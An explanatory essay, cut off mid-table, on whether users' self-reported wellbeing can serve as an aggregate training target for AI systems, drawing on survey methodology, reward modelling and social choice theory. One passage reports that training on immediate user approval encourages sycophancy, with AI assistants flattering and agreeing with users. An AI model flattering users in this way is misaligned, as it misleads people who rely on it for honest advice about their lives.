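# Can self-reported wellbeing serve as an aggregate target for AI systems?

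## Reported wellbeing and how an AI system could be set to maximise it

Self-reported wellbeing is a person's own answer, usually a number or a category, to a question about how happy or satisfied they are. Economists and psychologists have collected such answers for decades, and governments now do so routinely. By 2023 close to 90% of the countries in the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, asked about life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys, according to the OECD's guide for statistical offices, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025). The guide also reports that governments use the answers to track national trends, weigh budget proposals and carry out cost-benefit analysis.

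A developer could set an AI system to raise the average wellbeing its users report. That average would be an aggregate objective, meaning a number computed from many people's reports that the system is set to raise. Clicks and minutes of use are poor evidence of whether a product benefits anyone, and asking people how they are seems a better way to find out. Whether the average is a suitable target depends on how people get from their actual state to the number they pick.

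### Three kinds of report

The question statisticians recommend most is about life as a whole. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) words it as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" Respondents answer on a scale from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The OECD tells interviewers that it wants respondents' considered judgement, not their current mood. It also wants the question near the start of a survey, so that earlier questions about health or household finances don't affect the answer.

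Happiness questions often offer a few categories instead. The General Social Survey, which has tracked American adults since 1972, asks people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy. The OECD also has a numerical question about feelings, which asks people how happy they felt yesterday on a scale from 0 to 10. On that scale 10 means feeling happy "all of the time", so a 7 indicates how much of the day the person felt happy, whereas a 7 for life satisfaction is the person's judgement of their life.

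Ratings of a service or a chatbot's answer are much narrower than reports of wellbeing. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, asked 388 users of AI chat assistants to rate their overall satisfaction with each product from 1, "Extremely dissatisfied", to 5, "Extremely satisfied". Because the intervals between the five points are not necessarily equal, they chose statistical tests that use only the order of the answers. They still reported mean scores, as is usual. ChatGPT's mean was 3.83 among the earlier respondents and 3.62 among the later ones.

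These reports differ in what they are about and how quickly they change. Ratings of a chatbot's answers are the most convenient to train on because they arrive within seconds and by the million. But they are only loosely connected with how anyone's life is going, since a user can give an answer five stars on the worst day of their year. Life satisfaction is closest to what a developer might care about, but it is the hardest to train on because it shifts slowly and mostly for reasons unrelated to software. *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) lists this mismatch between slow changes in wellbeing and fast optimisation cycles among the difficulties of designing AI around wellbeing.

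### From a state to an answer, and from an answer to a reward

Let w_i stand for the underlying wellbeing of person i, the unobserved state behind their answer. For a life satisfaction question, that state is how satisfied the person really is with their life; for a product rating, it is how satisfied they are with the product. Nobody can measure w_i directly. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* that researchers therefore have to work with proxies such as self-reports, and that a proxy is only as good as its construct validity, meaning how closely it relates to the unobserved state.

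The person then turns the state into an answer. Call the rule by which they do so their reporting function, R_i, so that the answer is r_i = R_i(w_i). The rule takes in everything that stands between a state and a number: what the person imagines a 10 would be like, whom they compare themselves with, whether they think it rude or boastful to use the ends of the scale. The subscript on R matters, because it allows two people in the same state to give different answers. With n users, the system's target is

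average report = (1/n) × [R_1(w_1) + R_2(w_2) + … + R_n(w_n)].

The system never touches the w's in this formula except through the R's.

Training connects the target to behaviour. Developers first teach a language model to predict text and then adjust it using human judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the usual form, in which raters compare candidate responses and indicate which they prefer, and training on this feedback makes responses like the preferred ones more likely. Raters could not judge everything a model produces during training, so developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgements. The first model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring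 responses more probable. The procedure hardly changes if star ratings replace the comparisons. The reward model then predicts a rating, and the system learns to produce whatever gets the highest average predicted rating.

Large platforms have done something similar since the mid-2010s. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, reconstructed two cases from public documents. YouTube began asking viewers whether they were satisfied with particular recommendations, and its engineers added satisfaction to the recommender's objectives, alongside clicks and other signs of engagement. Facebook asked a panel of thousands of users which content they had found most meaningful. It then trained a model to predict which posts would lead to "meaningful social interactions" and moved those posts up the feed. In 2018, the company told investors that related changes to its video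 recommendations had cut time on the site by about 5%, or some 50 million hours a day. Stray found no public evaluation of whether users were better off.

Most users never fill in a survey, so such systems are set to maximise predicted answers. Prediction needs data about people as well as content. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026), a study of the AI-written summaries that search engines show, standard quality scores correlated only weakly with users' reported satisfaction. Methods that used only the query and the summary also predicted satisfaction less well than one that drew on searchers' behaviour. These results are a good argument for asking users rather than grading the text alone. But a model that predicts r_i accurately has learned R_i as well as w_i, so each person's habits of answering become part of the reward.

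The AI Safety Book's *Happiness*, a textbook section on AI systems that aim at human happiness, describes the most general design. Its "general purpose wellbeing function" would score every action available to a system by its effect on people. Researchers have built limited versions by training models on people's judgements of how pleasant various written scenarios are. One of these models scores pulling a lever so that a train hits one person instead of three at −4.6, and leaving the lever alone at −7.9. Most people would accept that ordering, but it is much less clear what the gap of 3.3 means, or whether it is as large as a gap of 3.3 elsewhere on the scale.

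### A computable target and a meaningful one

An optimiser can run without settling that. Any set of reports has an average, and ranking policies (the ways the system might behave towards its users) by that average puts them in a single order. If policy A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C. A system that maximises the average will therefore not cycle between policies, and its engineers can measure its progress to two decimal places. But this consistency is little reason to choose reported wellbeing as the target, because ranking policies by average shoe size would be just as consistent.

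A higher average may not mean more wellbeing, because a point on the scale may represent more wellbeing for one user than for another. Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, both answer 6 under policy A. Under policy B, Ana answers 4 and Ben answers 9, so the average rises from 6 to 6.5 and the system picks B. If a point means the same for both of them, B is the better choice, since Ben gains three points and Ana loses two. But suppose Ben tends to use strong language, and one of his points represents half as much wellbeing as one of Ana's. His gain is then worth only 1.5 of her points, less than the 2 she loses, so total wellbeing falls. The four answers are the same in both cases, so the system can't use them to determine whether B increases total wellbeing.

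Under another policy, C, both answer 7. C is better than A under either explanation, however Ben uses the scale, as long as each of them gives a higher answer only when better off.

An aggregate objective is coherent, in the sense used here, if its ranking of policies stays the same under every reading of the reports that the evidence leaves open. By this standard, the average report is coherent on the choice between A and C but not on the choice between A and B, at least until someone finds out how Ben uses the scale. The standard is demanding, but it does not require certainty about anyone's inner life. Evidence about how people answer can rule out some readings, which allows the average to settle more choices.

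### The case for aiming at wellbeing

People who argue for a wellbeing target mostly start from the faults of the present one. Anderson and colleagues object that training on immediate preferences rewards whatever pleases users in the next turn of a conversation, which encourages sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them). This does little harm when someone wants working code, but it matters more when people ask for advice about their marriages or careers. Anderson and colleagues cite research in which users readily followed personal advice from AI but their wellbeing did not improve. They propose only that providers offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that developers optimise and evaluate for long-term wellbeing.

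They use "wellbeing" to mean how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer run, which can conflict with how the person feels at the time. An athlete in training, for example, may be in some pain and still be glad of it. They suggest measuring wellbeing with follow-up surveys days or weeks after a conversation. Developers would first use the answers to evaluate systems, and would also use them for training once researchers had validated them. For studies, they point to existing instruments such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, a short questionnaire from 1985.

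The authors concede that such follow-ups would be noisy and intrusive, but argue that the alternative is worse because companies already optimise for engagement and retention, which can also shape people's lives in the long run, and nobody audits the effects. This is a fair answer about noise, since random error shrinks as reports accumulate. For the same reason, the OECD reserves its questions about yesterday's feelings for surveys of at least 2,000 people, so that untypical days cancel out. But larger samples do not remove systematic differences in how people use the scale.

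*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, calls for AI systems that actively support human flourishing. It insists that flourishing be "user-authored", meaning that individuals and communities should decide which goals a system pursues for them. The paper counts it as consented guidance when someone authorises a system to hold them to their own long-term aims, but as technocratic imposition when a company sets the aims. It proposes gathering people's own reports over long periods, alongside observed data, but warns against treating wellbeing as a single objective to maximise, because a system that optimises one proxy, such as happiness or productivity, may distort the flourishing it should serve.

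The life satisfaction question seems to suit the demand for user authorship, because respondents decide for themselves what a satisfying life contains. But this freedom also makes their answers harder to aggregate. One person may answer 8 because they fulfil their duties to family and another because they succeed at work, and the two may have different ideas of what would deserve a 10.

Stray had proposed a more managerial approach six years earlier. A company would identify the community its system affects, choose a wellbeing metric with that community, and use the metric to judge product teams, steer the algorithm, or both. It would revise the choice of metric as results came in. Much of the appeal is that the company can use measures experts have already debated. Stray praises the life satisfaction question in particular because the answers correlate with how people make major life decisions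 and are similarly reliable across cultures. However, reliability here means only that the answers are repeatable. People in the same state could still consistently answer 6 in one country and 8 in another.

The difficulty of comparing wellbeing reports may be a fundamental obstacle to combining the science of wellbeing with machine learning, although The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* says there is none.

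None of these proposals recommends a simple average of individual reports. Anderson and colleagues want several targets, with explicit limits on flattery and manipulation. Stray argues that no one can assess a community's wellbeing by adding up the wellbeing of its members, partly because what is good for each person separately can be bad for all of them together. But most training methods need a single number, and any number that combines many users' reports, however weighted, has the same difficulties as the average.

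Gabriel and colleagues warned in 2024 that cultures, demographic groups and individuals interpret questions and response scales differently, so people with equivalent wellbeing may report different levels of it. An assistant optimised on such data could serve some groups worse than others. The OECD nevertheless advises statistical offices that they can use mean scores to describe differences between population groups. This is safe for describing differences in answers, but it is safe for describing differences in wellbeing only where the reporting differences are small.

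### What the average takes for granted

Suppose every user had the same reporting function, it was a straight line, r = a + b × w with b above zero, and it never changed. Apart from rounding to whole numbers, the average report would then equal a + b × the average wellbeing. Anything that raised one would raise the other, and with a fixed number of users, total wellbeing would rise too. Each of these three assumptions can fail while the other two hold.

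One assumption is that the steps along the scale are equal, so that going from 2 to 3 takes as much extra wellbeing as going from 8 to 9. If the low steps are larger, a system can raise the average by lifting two contented people a point each while one miserable person drops a point, and leave the three of them worse off in total. Awan and colleagues declined to assume equal steps for their five-point ratings.

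Maximising reported wellbeing also assumes that different people use the scale in the same way. If they don't, as in the example of Ben and Ana, the system favours people whose answers vary most for a given change in their lives, because it cannot distinguish a larger benefit from a tendency to use more of the scale.

The last is that the scale stays the same over time. Someone who answers 7 today and 7 after a year with an AI assistant may be as well off as before, or may be better off but now have a higher standard for a 7. In the second case, the average does not show the benefit.

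## What adding up people's wellbeing requires

Adding Ana's answer to Ben's raises an old dispute in economics about whether anyone can compare one person's wellbeing with another's. In the 1930s the British economist Lionel Robbins attacked a popular argument for redistribution, that moving a pound from a rich person to a poor one must raise total satisfaction. An observer can learn that Ana prefers tea to coffee by watching what she orders. But no observation shows whether Ana enjoys her tea more than Ben enjoys his, because each of them can see only into their own mind. Robbins concluded that such comparisons are value judgements, which economists should not present as scientific findings.

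Later writers disagree about how far Robbins went. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) attributes to him the view that comparisons between people are meaningless. According to Mises Wire, an outlet of the Austrian school of economics, he did not go that far in his 1938 article. In that article, reprinted as *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Robbins, 1997), he called the practical implications of his disagreement with a fellow economist "very slender". Even the milder view is awkward for anyone who wants to maximise an average of reports. Adding Ana's points to Ben's one for one sets an exchange rate between them, and if no observation can support that rate, it is the developer's value judgement.

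### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding up wellbeing comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955), he proved that anyone who accepts two fairly modest principles must rank social outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities. The first is that evaluations of risky prospects, both for each person and for society, should follow expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty. The second, a Pareto principle, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

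*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the result using an example about fruit. Ana and Ben both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0 on each person's scale. If Ana finds an apple exactly as good as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, her utility for the apple is 0.6. Society's scale works the same way, with 1 for both getting bananas and 0 for both getting coconuts.

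How good is it, on society's scale, if Ana gets an apple and Ben a strawberry? Compare two lotteries. In one, a coin toss decides whether both get these fruits or both get coconuts. In the other, the toss decides which of them gets their fruit while the other gets a coconut. Each person has the same even chance of the same fruit in both lotteries, so by the Pareto principle the lotteries are equally good. The value of the two fruits together must therefore equal the value of Ana's apple with a coconut for Ben, plus the value of Ben's strawberry with a coconut for Ana. And when Ben gets a coconut whatever happens, society's ranking has to follow Ana's, so the value of her apple is her utility for it multiplied by a constant. The result is

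social value = α × Ana's utility + β × Ben's utility,

where α is the value of a banana for Ana and a coconut for Ben, and β is the value of the reverse.

The premises don't fix α and β. The two weights must add up to 1, since two bananas have value 1, but 0.5 and 0.5 satisfy every premise, and so do 0.9 and 0.1. Choosing between these pairs means judging whether getting a banana instead of a coconut matters more for Ana or for Ben, which is the kind of comparison Robbins thought no observation could settle. Multiplying each person's utilities by their weight in advance turns the formula into a plain sum, but the same judgement is then built into the units of each person's utility.

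The philosopher Hilary Greaves accepts this criticism in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, granting that Harsanyi established at most a weighted version of utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total wellbeing. She defends him against a different objection from Amartya Sen and John Weymark, that utilities inferred from attitudes to risk may not measure wellbeing at all. She answers that "wellbeing" had no precise quantitative meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was free to supply one. Her answer may rescue utilitarianism, but it does little to justify adding up survey responses, because the theorem adds up numbers inferred from how people rank gambles, and a life satisfaction answer of 6 is not inferred that way.

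### What each kind of information permits

Sen asked how much comparison between people each rule needs. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* (1970), he objected that economists had considered only two extremes, in which people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all. The framework he and others built in the 1970s covers the cases in between. It starts from an impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

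Arrow looked for a rule that turns individual rankings of policies into one social ranking. He set four conditions, which Roberts restates. The rule must work for every combination of individual rankings. Its ranking of two policies must depend only on how people rank those two. If everyone prefers one policy to another, the rule must rank it higher. No single person may dictate the result. Arrow proved that with three or more policies, no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting, for instance, can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. If one voter ranks three policies x, y, z, another y, z, x and a third z, x, y, then majorities prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

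Sen argued that Arrow's rules had too little information, because a ranking shows neither how strong a preference is nor how one person compares with another. He replaced each person's ranking with a number for each policy, and asked which facts about these numbers are meaningful. Converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, changes the numbers but not which day was warmer or which rise was larger, so only statements of those kinds are about the weather. Likewise, if two sets of wellbeing numbers carry the same information, an acceptable rule must rank the policies the same way on both.

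d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, worked out which rules pass this test under several assumptions, and Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, survey the results. The table keeps Arrow's conditions, apart from the ban on dictators. Its last three rows also require anonymity, meaning that swapping people's names must not affect the ranking. Every b is positive.

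| What is known about wellbeing | Changes that leave the information the same | Rules that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's order of policies, no comparison between people | A separate increasing function for each person, f_i(w_i) | Dictatorship |
| Each person's order and the sizes of their own gains, no comparison between people | A separate shift and stretch for each person, a_i + b_i × w_i | Dictatorship |
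| Levels comparable between people | One increasing function for everyone, f(w_i) | Rules that follow one rank, such as the worst off |
| Units comparable between people | A separate shift for each person, but a common stretch, a_i + b × w_i | The sum |
| Both levels and units comparable | A common shift and a common stretch, a + b × w_i | The sum, priority to the worst off, and some compromises |

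As the second row shows, knowing how Ana's gains compare with one another surprisingly allows no better rule than knowing only how she ranks the policies. This is because a comparison of two policies uses just two numbers per person, and a shift and a stretch can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, Ana's 4 and 6 can become 0 and 100. A finer answer scale therefore cannot solve the problem, however carefully each user fills it in. d'Aspremont and Gevers also considered people who share an origin but not a unit, and proved that this too is equivalent to having no comparison between people.

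The table has no row for cases where each person's gains can be measured and levels of wellbeing can be compared between people, but units cannot. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that comparing levels makes the units comparable too. If Ana and Ben start out equally well off and both move to a different level where they are again equally well off, their wellbeing must have changed by the same amount, which serves as a common unit.

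### Units for a sum, levels for the worst off

Suppose Ana now answers 4 and Ben answers 5. Policy X would raise Ana's answer by 2 and not affect Ben's, while policy Y would raise Ben's by 3 and not affect Ana's. The answers add up to 11 under X and 12 under Y, so Y has the higher total. But if one of Ana's points is worth two of Ben's, as in the earlier example, X does more good, because Ana's gain is worth 4 of Ben's points and Y raises Ben's answer by only 3. The two policies do equal good if one of Ana's points is worth 1.5 of Ben's.

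Where each person's scale begins makes no difference to this choice. Perhaps Ana dislikes giving high numbers, and all her answers sit 3 points too low. Correcting them gives sums of 14 and 15, and Y is still ahead by one. With a common unit the separate origins always cancel:

sum of (a_i + b × w_i) under Y − sum of (a_i + b × w_i) under X = b × (total wellbeing under Y − total wellbeing under X).

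If each person has a separate b_i, it can't be factored out of the sum, and the left-hand side can be positive while total wellbeing falls. The origins cancel only because the same people appear on both sides of the comparison. If a product loses ten users who habitually answer low and gains ten who habitually answer high, its average reported wellbeing will rise, even if the new users are no better off than the people they replaced.

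Giving priority to the worst off requires comparing people's levels of wellbeing, which ranking policies by the sum does not. The simplest such rule, maximin, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks policies by the wellbeing of whoever is worst off. (A refinement, leximin, settles ties by looking at the next worst off, and so on up.) In the raw reports, the lowest answer is Ben's 5 under X and Ana's 4 under Y, so maximin selects X. Adding the missing 3 points to Ana's answers leaves the lowest answer at 5 under X but raises it to 7 under Y, so maximin now selects Y, even though the order of the sums hasn't changed.

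A recoding that stretches the lower part of the scale for everyone has the opposite effect. Suppose 4, 5, 6 and 8 become 1, 5, 7 and 9. The sum is now 12 for X and 10 for Y, which reverses the original order, but X's lowest answer is still higher than Y's. So a developer who wants to maximise a sum needs to know how much wellbeing one point represents for each user, and one who wants to help the worst off needs to know how high each user tends to answer at a given level of wellbeing. Researchers have measured both kinds of difference between users.

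A common unit also requires more than being able to say who gains more. Roberts gives the case of two policies where switching from one to the other benefits one person more than it harms either of two others. This does not settle whether the gain exceeds the two losses combined. To settle that, we have to match one person's gains against another's in further situations, so that we can mark off equal amounts of wellbeing to use as a unit.

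Even when wellbeing levels and units are comparable between people, few rules are possible. Roberts gives the example of a two-person society whose rule ranks wellbeing of (10, 10) as exactly as good as (8, 14). Halving or doubling the distances from 10 changes only the common origin and unit, so the rule must also rank (10, 10) as exactly as good as (9, 12) and (6, 18). It can't be lenient about small inequalities and stricter about large ones. Blackorby and Bossert report that if the rule must also disregard people whom a choice doesn't affect, and must not favour the better off in every conflict, the sum and leximin are almost the only options left.

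### Giving everyone the same range or the same spread

If no one can observe the exchange rate between Ana's points and Ben's, a designer could set it by convention. Relative utilitarianism does this by scoring each person's worst available option as 0 and their best as 1, then adding up the scores. With the present situation included as an option, Ana's answers range from 4 to 6 and Ben's from 5 to 8. X scores 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, and Y scores the reverse, so the policies tie.

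The convention assumes that the distance from worst to best is equally large for everyone. This has some appeal as a principle for sharing out influence, since it resembles giving each person one vote, but it is hard to believe as a measure of wellbeing. If Ana is nearly blind and can use an assistant only with one display setting, while Ben merely prefers the look of the other, relative utilitarianism counts their stakes as equal. It therefore gives too little weight to whoever has the most to gain or lose. Harsanyi's theorem does not support the convention either, because in the fruit example both people's scales already ran from 0 to 1 and the theorem still did not determine the weights.

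The result also depends on which options are included. Add a policy Z under which Ana would answer 2 and Ben 5. Nobody prefers Z to X or Y, but it doubles Ana's range, so her move from 4 to 6 now covers only half of it. X now scores 1 in total and Y scores 1.5. Adding Z has broken the tie in Ben's favour. Arrow's condition about judging two policies on their own was meant to prevent this.

Variance normalisation equalises the typical spread of people's scores instead of the extremes. The designer subtracts each person's mean and divides by their standard deviation, calculated over either the available policies or the person's past answers. A single extreme answer then has less influence, but the method assumes that everyone's wellbeing varies by the same amount. Someone with a relapsing illness may have answers with a standard deviation of 3 because their wellbeing really varies that much.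 If a steadier user's standard deviation is 0.5, a three-point recovery for the patient counts the same as a half-point improvement for the other user. The calculation also fails for a user who has answered 7 every time, because their standard deviation is zero.

Range normalisation and variance normalisation can give the same people different relative weights. Suppose that one of ten policies would harm Ana and five would harm Ben, and that the policies don't otherwise differ for either of them. Range normalisation counts the harm to each person as 1. On that scale, the standard deviation is 0.3 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben, so variance normalisation counts Ana's harm as about 3.3 and Ben's as 2. Neither method takes into account how badly Ana or Ben would suffer.

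When only rankings are available, the Borda rule is a cruder way to normalise them. It gives a person's worst option 0, the next 1, the next 2, and so on. Roberts interprets this as the best guess of a utilitarian who knows only people's rankings and has no reason to think one step larger than another. Adding up the pairwise preferences that developers use to train language models would require the same guess. The guess is reasonable in the absence of other evidence, but harder to defend once there is evidence that the steps differ.

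### Rough comparisons and what they can settle

People nevertheless compare each other's wellbeing every day. Harsanyi gives the example of having a spare ticket for a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. This question makes sense, and it concerns differences in wellbeing, which are what a sum requires. He thought people answer it by estimating how someone with a particular upbringing, temperament and tastes would fare in a given situation. The psychological laws behind such estimates are the same for everyone. Because nobody knows these laws well, the estimates will often be wrong, but that doesn't make them meaningless.

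Harsanyi expected people to make the worst errors when judging others from a very different cultural and social background. He also doubted that an outsider could ever tell whether devotees of esoteric abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim. He thought few decisions depend on such cases. That was plausible for someone choosing among friends, but a company with users in a hundred countries makes cross-cultural comparisons whenever it averages their ratings.

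In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng hopes for something firmer than everyday judgement and adopts the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of using the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice as the unit. This would give people's points a common meaning if a barely noticeable increase is worth the same to everyone. Otherwise, the method gives extra weight to people who notice finer differences.

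Sen answered that an imprecise comparison can still be useful. In one of his examples, quoted by Roberts, hardly anyone doubts that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost. Suppose a million Romans each lost one point and Nero gained ten. Total wellbeing would have risen only if one of Nero's points was worth more than 100,000 of theirs, which we can reject without knowing exactly how their points compare.

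Under partial comparability, one person's point is worth between b and 1/b times as much as anyone else's. One policy ranks above another only if its total is higher at every exchange rate within those limits. If b is 1, the rule is the ordinary sum and ranks every pair of policies. If b is close to 0, it ranks a policy higher only when someone gains and nobody loses, as the Pareto principle does. For values in between, it ranks more pairs than the Pareto principle but not all of them, which is how *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2010) describes Sen's proposal. A change is a sure improvement when b times the points gained exceeds the points lost, so if b is 0.5, the gains must be more than twice the losses.

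For policies X and Y, if b is 0.8, one of Ana's points is worth between 0.8 and 1.25 of Ben's. The break-even rate of 1.5 is outside that range, so Y is better. If b is 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 2, which includes 1.5, so we can't tell from the reports which policy is better. This is the earlier test of coherence, where b is the limit the evidence sets on how differently people use the scale.

An optimiser still has to act when two policies are unranked. Roberts suggests attaching probabilities to the possible exchange rates and choosing the policy with the higher expected sum, which ranks every pair but requires some guesswork. The ranking can also reverse depending on whose points are held fixed, even when the probabilities stay the same. Suppose one of Ana's points is equally likely to be worth 0.5 or 3 of Ben's. Counted in Ben's points, X is worth 1 or 6, an average of 3.5, and beats Y's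 3. Counted in Ana's points, Y is worth 6 or 1, an average of 3.5, and beats X's 2.

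## Unequal steps on the scale and the reversal of group rankings

Even if one of Ana's points equaled one of Ben's, adding their scores could still mislead if the steps along the scale are unequal. Researchers usually code the answers "not too happy", "pretty happy" and "very happy" as 1, 2 and 3 and take the mean, but the codes 1, 2 and 10 preserve the order equally well. Replacing the codes with others in the same order is called recoding, and it can change which of two groups has the higher average.

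Bond and Lang (2019) drew the most pessimistic conclusion from this in *The sad truth about happiness scales*. They argue that survey answers almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average, and that the standard statistical models give an answer only because of the assumptions they make. They reach this result even when they assume that everyone uses the scale in the same way, an assumption they rejected wherever they could test it.

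### What the answers alone can establish

Someone who answers "pretty happy" could be anywhere between two thresholds. The outer categories, "very happy" and "not too happy", are even less informative because each is bounded on only one side.

Suppose group A seems happier than group B. To be sure that A's mean is higher, however happiness is distributed within the categories, we have to consider the worst case for A. Anyone in A who answered "not too happy" might be miserable enough to pull A's mean below B's, so A must have nobody in the bottom category. By the same reasoning, B must have nobody in the top category. A's "pretty happy" members might also all be just above the lower threshold, and B's just below the upper one. A's mean is therefore certain to be at least as high as B's only if the share of A answering "very happy" is at least as large as the share of B answering "pretty happy".

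Real groups rarely meet these conditions. In the empirical appendix to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, Bond and Lang (2018) checked nine well-known findings of happiness research, on subjects such as marriage, disability and national income, and none met them. The closest to an exception was in an international survey, where none of the 1,300 Malaysian respondents said they were "not at all happy". Respondents in every other country used all four categories, so even Malaysia's place in the ranking could not be determined.

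### How a recoding reverses a ranking

Researchers handle this by assuming a shape for the distribution, usually the normal bell curve. With three categories and the two thresholds set at 0 and 1, each group's answers then determine its mean and variance, because only one bell curve puts the observed shares of people below, between and above the thresholds.

The trouble starts when the two curves differ in width. Take a group whose wellbeing w follows a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², and replace w with exp(c × w), where c is any positive number. Everyone stays in the same order, but the top of the scale stretches and the bottom shrinks, more strongly the larger c is. The recoded distribution is log-normal, with a long right tail, and its mean is

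exp(c × μ + c² × σ² / 2).

The variance now counts in a group's favour, because a widely spread group has more people far up the scale, where the recoding has stretched it. Group A stays ahead of group B as long as

c × μ_A + c² × σ_A² / 2 > c × μ_B + c² × σ_B² / 2.

Dividing both sides by c and rearranging gives the value at which the two groups draw level:

c = 2(μ_A − μ_B) / (σ_B² − σ_A²).

Let A have mean 1.0 and variance 1.0, and B mean 0.9 and variance 1.4. The turning point is c = 2 × 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.5. At c = 0.25, the recoded means are 1.32 for A and 1.31 for B, so A is still slightly ahead. At c = 0.5 both are 1.87, and at c = 1 B is ahead, 4.95 to 4.48, although no respondent has changed an answer. The thresholds are recoded too, so the recoded curves predict exactly the same share of people in each category as the bell curves did, and we can't determine from the answers which version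 is right.

This recoding reverses the ranking when the group with the lower mean has the larger variance. When that group has the smaller variance, −exp(−c × w) reverses the ranking by stretching the bottom of the scale instead of the top. The ranking holds under both recodings only if the groups' variances are exactly equal. Bond and Lang point out that a statistical test can fail to find a difference in variance but can never prove that there is none.

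Bond and Lang judge how extreme a recoding is by comparing it with American incomes and wealth, whose long right tails pull the mean up to the 74th and 80th percentile respectively. In the worked example, c = 0.5 puts the mean at about the 60th percentile in group A and the 62nd in group B, which is much less skewed than income. They think it would be very hard to argue that a distribution shaped like that of money is less plausible for happiness than a bell curve, though they don't claim that happiness has that shape.

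### What happened to nine well-known findings

Nearly all of the nine findings disappeared or reversed under recodings that made happiness no more skewed than American wealth. For example, married men were happier than single men when happiness was assumed to be normally distributed, but single men overtook them at c = 0.32, well before their happiness would be as skewed as income. The two exceptions were the findings that disabled people are less happy than others and that married women are happier than unmarried women. Bond and Lang don't regard even these two as secure, because they tried only one family of recodings.

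Bond and Lang used World Values Survey answers from people in 59 countries who were asked how happy they were. They ranked the countries by mean happiness under several assumptions, and the rankings changed drastically. The outer columns here use c = 1.72, which makes happiness in the average country as skewed as American wealth, to the left in one column and to the right in the other.

| Country | Rank with a long right tail | Rank under a normal curve | Rank with a long left tail |
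|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 1 | 5 | 59 |
| Ghana | 2 | 7 | 57 |
| Uzbekistan | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Sweden | 24 | 12 | 5 |
| United States | 26 | 21 | 17 |
| Iraq | 59 | 59 | 51 |

Nigeria goes from happiest to least happy because its estimated variance is large. A large variance raises a country's rank when the top of the scale is stretched and lowers it when the bottom is. The rank correlation between the two skewed lists is 0.19, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Both recodings are fairly strong, but Uzbekistan and Iraq keep their places under them.

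A milder recoding was enough to change economists' estimates, based on life satisfaction data, of how much inflation a government should accept to avoid unemployment. Using answers from 14 European countries, Bond and Lang found that under the normal assumption a percentage point of unemployment did as much harm as 1.73 points of inflation, close to an influential earlier estimate. At c = 0.375 the ratio fell to 1.00. When happiness was assumed to be as skewed as income, unemployment seemed to raise average happiness, though that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Stretching the bottom of the scale instead raised the ratio to about 2.1.

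### A recoding or a value judgement

Bond and Lang think that ratio moves because the people whom unemployment hurts most are probably near the bottom of the distribution, while the happiest people tend to have secure jobs. Stretching the bottom of the scale therefore gives the losses of the unemployed more weight, and stretching the top gives them less. Bond and Lang conclude that choosing a recoding is equivalent to choosing a social welfare function, a rule for weighing one person's wellbeing against another's. Left-skewed recodings give priority to the unhappy, and right-skewed ones to the happy.

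Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, object to conflating unequal steps on the scale with extra concern for miserable people. If the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" really is twice as large an increase in happiness as the next step, giving it twice the weight is accurate measurement. Caring more about miserable people is an ethical position, which someone could hold even if all the steps were equal.

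They are right about the difference, but it can't be seen in a trained AI system. One developer might double the reward for moving users off the lowest rating because she thinks the step is large, and another might do so because he thinks unhappy users deserve priority. Both would produce the same system. Their reasons matter when someone proposes to correct the codes, because better evidence about how people use the scale could change the first developer's mind but should not affect the second's.

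### When no recoding can reverse the result

Kaiser and Vendrik's main contribution is a simple test. It rests on the fact that the mean of any set of coded answers equals the lowest code plus, for every step, the size of the step times the share of people who answer above it. The difference between two policies is therefore

difference in means = Δ_1 × D_1 + Δ_2 × D_2 + … ,

where Δ_k is the size of step k, and D_k is how much larger the share of users answering above that step is under one policy than under the other. A recoding can change the Δs but has to keep them positive. If all the Ds have the same sign, no recoding can reverse the ranking of the two policies. If the signs differ, some recoding can.

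Here is an invented example, in which a company asks users to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5.

| Users answering above | Present policy | New policy | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 86% | −4 |
| 2 | 80% | 78% | −2 |
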